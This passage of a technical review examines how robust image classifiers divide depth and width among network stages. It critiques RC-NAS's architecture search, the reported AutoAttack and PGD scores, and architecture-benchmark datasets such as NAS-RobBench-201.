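Networks without shrinking stages have scored higher than any of these residual networks did without MeanSparse. Wu, Song and colleagues (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025) trained vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them at one resolution and width throughout. With Wang and colleagues' images, their largest network reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. A smaller one reached 71.31% on CIFAR-10 after 2,000 epochs, beating both versions of WRN-70-16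 with less compute (21.85G FLOPs).

Generated data was essential to this result. In a shorter test, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.85% with only real images to 73.77% when 90% of the images were generated. Reaching 74.97% also took 10,000 epochs, and Wu, Song and colleagues did not train a residual network for that long. They called the Ra network's 0.4-point gain "mere" and thought further changes to wide residual networks were unlikely to help much. Their evidence for that forecast is weak, because it comes from one comparison at the largest size, where the Ra gain is smallest.

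None of these studies tests a smaller last stage by itself on generated images at equal compute. Two existing networks, WRN-82-8 and Ra WRN-28-10, are close to a suitable pair for that test. Both have stages of 128, 256 and 512 channels. WRN-82-8 has 13 blocks in every stage and needs 11.5G FLOPs, while Ra WRN-28-10 has 14, 16 and 3 blocks and needs 9.8G. Their published scores of 71.59% and 65.11% are not comparable, because WRN-82-8 was trained on 300 million generated images and Ra WRN-28-10 on one million. Training both on the same images, without the Ra network's new stem and squeeze-and-excitation modules, would show what the ten extra blocks in WRN-82-8's last stage contribute.

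## 2023 to 2026: searches over stage sizes and families of networks trained in full

RobustScaling and the Ra designs use the same proportions for every attack and dataset. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness*, a 2024 paper by Dingrong Wang and colleagues (not the Wang group that trained on generated images), replaces fixed proportions with a learned policy. Its method, RC-NAS, starts with a large uniform network, called the teacher, and removes depth and width from each stage by amounts that depend on the attack, the dataset and a compute budget. Unlike the searches of 2019 to 2021, RC-NAS sets the size of each stage directly.

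### How the policy sizes each stage

The teachers are WRN-28-10, WRN-34-12, WRN-46-14 and WRN-70-16, for budgets of 5G, 10G, 20G and 40G FLOPs. The policy is a small neural network whose inputs describe a task, meaning one combination of teacher, dataset and attack. The inputs include the depth and width of each teacher stage, whether the stage halves the grid, and whether it uses the redesigned block from the 2022 study. They also include the teacher's compute and, as a measure of the attack's severity, the change in the teacher's output per unit of pixel change under the attack. The 2021 study averaged this same ratio to get its empirical Lipschitz constant.

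For each stage, the policy gives a probability distribution over the shares of depth and width to keep, and probabilities for block options such as the activation function. The search draws a design from these distributions, trains it adversarially and measures its robust accuracy $A_{student}$ on 256 held-out images. A design within the budget then earns the reward

$$r = C(2 - C)\,\frac{A_{student}}{A_{teacher}}$$

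where $C$ is a compression ratio. The penalty for exceeding the budget starts at zero and grows during the search, until every such design earns −1. After each design, an update to the policy makes choices that earned a high reward more likely.

Dingrong Wang and colleagues do not define $C$ clearly. In their figures it is the share of a stage that remains, but they also write that the factor $C(2-C)$ encourages compression, which is true only if $C$ is the share removed. Under that second definition, compression has a large effect. Removing 60% of the network instead of 50% raises the factor from 0.75 to 0.84, or by 12%. With WRN-28-10 as the teacher, a design would need about six more points of robust accuracy to get the same increase.

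If $C$ counts parameters, the reward also favours a small last stage for reasons unrelated to robustness. The last stage holds 76% of a uniform teacher's parameters, so halving that stage's parameters removes 38% of the total, while halving the first stage's removes about 2%.

The search first trains its policy on randomly drawn tasks for 100 rounds, which takes about 45 hours. Each round trains five designs for five epochs each, for a total of 500 networks. The search then adapts the policy to a single target task in ten more iterations, which takes three to nine hours. Finally, Dingrong Wang and colleagues draw a design and train it with TRADES.

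### The layouts for clean and attacked images

The most detailed layouts are for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64×64 images in 200 classes. The published version and the preprint list the same shares of depth and width for each stage. The widening factors in the table follow from the width shares.

| Teacher | Target | Depth kept, stages 1–3 | Width kept, stages 1–3 | Widening factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
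| WRN-46-14 | Clean accuracy | 75%, 75%, 56% | 79%, 71%, 57% | 11-10-8 |
| WRN-46-14 | AutoAttack | 94%, 94%, 31% | 93%, 93%, 29% | 13-13-4 |
| WRN-70-16 | Clean accuracy | 67%, 67%, 61% | 62%, 69%, 50% | 10-11-8 |
| WRN-70-16 | AutoAttack | 78%, 78%, 44% | 81%, 81%, 38% | 13-13-6 |

The last stage shrank most in all four cases, but the reward alone could explain this. With AutoAttack as the target, the policy removed less from the first two stages and much more from the last than it did with the other target. This difference is more informative, because the reward has the same form for both targets.

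RobustScaling sets the depths of the three stages at 2:2:1 and their widening factors at 2:2.5:1. The AutoAttack layout from WRN-46-14 has a proportionally smaller last stage, with ratios of about 3:3:1 for depth and 3.3:3.3:1 for width. The layout from WRN-70-16 is closer to RobustScaling's ratios, at about 1.8:1.8:1 for depth and 2.2:2.2:1 for width. Both layouts have equal widths in the first two stages, like w10-10-4 from 2021, and lack the wider middle stage favoured by the 2022 grid results.

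On CIFAR, the share of the last stage's width that the policy kept also depended on the budget. With AutoAttack as the target, the policy kept a larger share at 5G than at 10G, especially on CIFAR-100. Dingrong Wang and colleagues suggest that a small network needs the extra width to classify well, while a larger one has more capacity than it needs. If so, using a single ratio for all budgets would cut the last stage too much in small networks or too little in large ones.

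The exact layouts are uncertain because the reported shares do not match the reported network sizes. The AutoAttack shares, applied to the real stages of WRN-46-14 and WRN-70-16, would give networks of about 11G and 14G FLOPs, but the paper reports 18.4G and 38.9G. The new block does not explain the difference, since it needs about as much compute as the basic block in the same layout. The depth shares also do not give whole numbers of blocks. WRN-46-14 has seven blocks per stage, and 94% of seven is 6.6. The shares would fit teachers with 16 and 18 blocks per stage, but both networks would then need roughly 25G FLOPs, which matches neither reported figure.

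The paper also gives Lipschitz constants for two networks at each budget: 2.96 and 2.04 at 20G, and 3.9 and 2.5 at 40G. The lower value apparently belongs to the learned layout and the higher to the RobustResNet. This is consistent with the view that a smaller last stage makes a network smoother, but two pairs of networks are too few to show that the constant predicts robust accuracy.

### The AutoAttack results

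The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the uniform teachers, the RobustResNets and the RC-NAS networks. The sizes are those of the RC-NAS networks on CIFAR.

| Budget | CIFAR-10: teacher | RobustResNet | RC-NAS | CIFAR-100: RobustResNet | RC-NAS | Parameters | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G | 51.66% | 54.42% | 57.66% | 26.75% | 29.35% | 18.8M | 4.98G |
| 10G | 51.97% | 55.49% | 58.68% | 27.68% | 30.79% | 37.4M | 9.67G |
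| 20G | 52.63% | 55.84% | 59.21% | 28.48% | 31.75% | 68.5M | 18.4G |
| 40G | 52.80% | 56.29% | 59.98% | 29.00% | 32.02% | 129M | 35.8G |

RC-NAS scored 3.2 to 3.7 points higher than the RobustResNets on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 to 3.3 points higher on CIFAR-100, with slightly fewer parameters and less compute. At 20G, it scored 6 points higher than WRN-34-R on CIFAR-10.

The paper doesn't show that these leads come from stage sizes, because the RC-NAS policy also chooses block options and no test changes only the stage sizes. Leads this large would be surprising from stage sizes alone, because in the 2022 study, changing the layout of a network that already had the new block added only 0.12 points under CW40 at about 39G FLOPs.

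Dingrong Wang and colleagues write that they trained all the baselines in this comparison under the same conditions, but their CIFAR scores for the uniform networks, WRN-34-R and the RobustResNets equal the ones Huang and colleagues had published, including the standard deviations. They evidently copied these scores, so the table does not report an independent retraining of the reduced networks. RobustBench does not retrain them either, because it tests trained networks that researchers submit.

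The attack may also have been weaker for the RC-NAS networks. According to the text and the pseudocode, Dingrong Wang and colleagues created the adversarial test images by attacking the teacher, then tested the compressed network on them. Images made this way don't expose many of the weaknesses that a direct attack on the compressed network would find. Huang and colleagues attacked each network directly, so if that description is accurate, the two sets of scores are not comparable and the RC-NAS scores are probably too high.

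Each row of RC-NAS scores also seems to mix several networks. Dingrong Wang and colleagues adapt the policy separately for each attack and for clean images, and report each final network's score on the target its policy was adapted for. A user needs both accuracies from the same network, but the clean accuracy of 86.32% and the AutoAttack accuracy of 57.66% at 5G may belong to different networks, even though the table gives only one size.

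Some of the other results are implausible. The paper reports accuracy under PGD-20 at four perturbation bounds:

| Network | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-NAS, 5G | 61.05% | 60.48% | 60.32% | 60.15% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 59.15% | 58.74% | 58.52% | 58.37% |
| RC-NAS, 10G | 61.45% | 61.08% | 60.95% | 60.74% |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 59.79% | 59.72% | 60.78% | 60.39% |

Quadrupling the bound lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in three of the networks and raised it in the fourth. Every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 12/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the bound grows. In Peng and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, doubling the bound from 4/255 to 8/255 cut one network's accuracy from 33.05% to 15.36%. The 8/255 scores for the RobustResNets match the 2022 results, so the error is probably in the other three columns.

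The Tiny-ImageNet scores have a similar problem. RobustResNet-A3 has 21.50% accuracy under PGD-20 and 25.84% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the stricter test, so accuracy under it should be lower at the same bound. The scores are also reversed for RobustResNet-A4 and both RC-NAS networks, but not for the uniform teachers.

A version of the search without the first phase better indicates how much the policy depends on its practice tasks. When Dingrong Wang and colleagues trained the policy only on the target task, its networks came within about 0.6 points of the RobustResNet under AutoAttack in four of six comparisons. At 5G on CIFAR-10, for example, the policy's network reached 54.12%, against 54.42% for the RobustResNet. Of the other two comparisons, the policy was ahead by 2.2 points in one and behind by 11.4 in the other.

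The sixth result, for CIFAR-10 at 10G, is doubtful. Its row has the same clean accuracy as the 5G row, the same four error margins and the same digits after the decimal point in every score. Two separate experiments would almost never produce such a match. By the paper's figures, a policy trained on one task did little better than the 2022 ratios in most cases, and nearly all of the reported advantage came from training on other tasks.

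The paper also offers a proof that compression improves robustness, but it covers a two-layer network and assumes that compression shrinks the terms of its bound. The proof therefore does not explain why the last stage of a deep network should be compressed the most.

### Benchmarks that cover a whole search space

Other researchers avoid having to choose candidates by training or testing every network in a small space. NAS-Bench-201, a standard architecture search space, has 15,625 possible cells. Each cell has six connections, and each connection is one of five options: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, an identity link or nothing. Removing equivalent cells leaves 6,466 different networks.

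A dataset from 2023 gives the accuracy of all 6,466 networks under common attacks and under image corruptions such as noise. Because these networks had only ordinary training, the dataset cannot show which cells benefit most from adversarial training. Researchers can still use it to find which cells are less fragile without a defence, and to test whether a quick measurement can replace a full attack.

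Wu, Liu and colleagues filled this gap in 2024 with NAS-RobBench-201, which gives clean and robust accuracy for the same 6,466 designs after adversarial training. It covers three image datasets, with three training runs per network. The repeated runs let researchers tell a real difference between two architectures from chance, which the single scores in the 2021 grid do not allow. Researchers can also test a search method by checking whether the candidates it ranks highest are among the best in the benchmark after full training.

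Neither dataset can show how best to divide capacity among stages, because every network in the space has three stages of five cells each, with 16, 32 and 64 channels. A cell with six 3×3 convolutions has 6 × 9 × 16² = 13,824 weights in the first stage and 6 × 9 × 64² = 221,184 in the third. Changing the operations changes both numbers by the same factor, so the weights in the cells always divide among the stages in the ratio 1:4:16. This puts 76% of them in the last stage, the same share as in WRN-34-10. The three stages also use equal compute in every network.

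The networks are also small. The largest has about 1.5 million parameters, roughly a thirtieth as many as WRN-34-10. Wu, Chen and colleagues found in 2020 that how strongly adversarial training should regularise a network depends on its width, so a ranking of cells at this size may not hold in wide networks.

The two grids that Shihua Huang and colleagues trained in 2022 each vary either the depths or the widths of the stages and hold the other fixed, so they do not cover the joint choices of depth and width that the RC-NAS policy makes.

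### What short or shared training can establish

A search has to score many designs, and full adversarial training is too slow for that. RC-NAS trained 500 designs for five epochs each in about 45 hours. At that rate, training each for 100 epochs would take about 900 hours.

A rough score does not invalidate the final result if researchers train the top-ranked network in full, attack it directly and compare it with a suitable control. A poor ranking only makes them more likely to miss a better network. The scoring method matters much more when researchers draw general conclusions from the candidates, for instance that robust networks have a small last stage.

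Scoring on 256 images is too imprecise for such conclusions about individual designs. At an accuracy near 50%, sampling alone gives each score a standard error of about 3 points, compared with 0.5 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set. Most gains from a new stage layout are 1 to 3 points. Averaging over hundreds of designs can still reveal a broad trend, but can hardly distinguish a widening factor of 4 in the last stage from one of 6.

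Short training also hides some of the effects under study. Robust overfitting usually begins long after the fifth epoch, so a short run can't show the benefit of a design that mainly reduces overfitting. Deep, narrow networks may need more epochs to reach their final ranking. If so, the shapes that did best in the 2022 experiments would rank too low after short training.

In a supernet, candidates share weights that were not trained for any one of them. Guo and colleagues found that a few epochs of adversarial fine-tuning greatly improved a candidate's robust accuracy, so they fine-tuned candidates before ranking them. A candidate's score before fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on how well the shared weights suit it. If a supernet let stages differ in width, the narrow version of a stage would normally use some of the wide version's channels, and its score could depend on which ones.

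Searches often use a smaller network than the final one, too. In *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, Ou and colleagues (2024) searched for 50 epochs with eight cells and 24 initial channels, and gave the adversarial loss a coefficient of 0.1. They then built the final network from 20 cells with 64 initial channels and trained it for 200 epochs with seven-step PGD. They concluded that networks that are both accurate and robust tend to have one kind of structure near the input and another near the output. This supports the idea that position in the network matters, but it does not give a size for any stage. Ning and colleagues had also shown that the ranking of two designs can change when both become larger.

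A search that ranks networks by PGD accuracy tends to favor those whose robustness PGD overstates most, and this bias grows with the number of candidates. Even without a large automated search, WRN-34-R lost more than half of its PGD-20 advantage under AutoAttack when the 2021 study trained it with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Running AutoAttack on the final network reveals the error in its score but cannot recover a better candidate that the PGD ranking eliminated.
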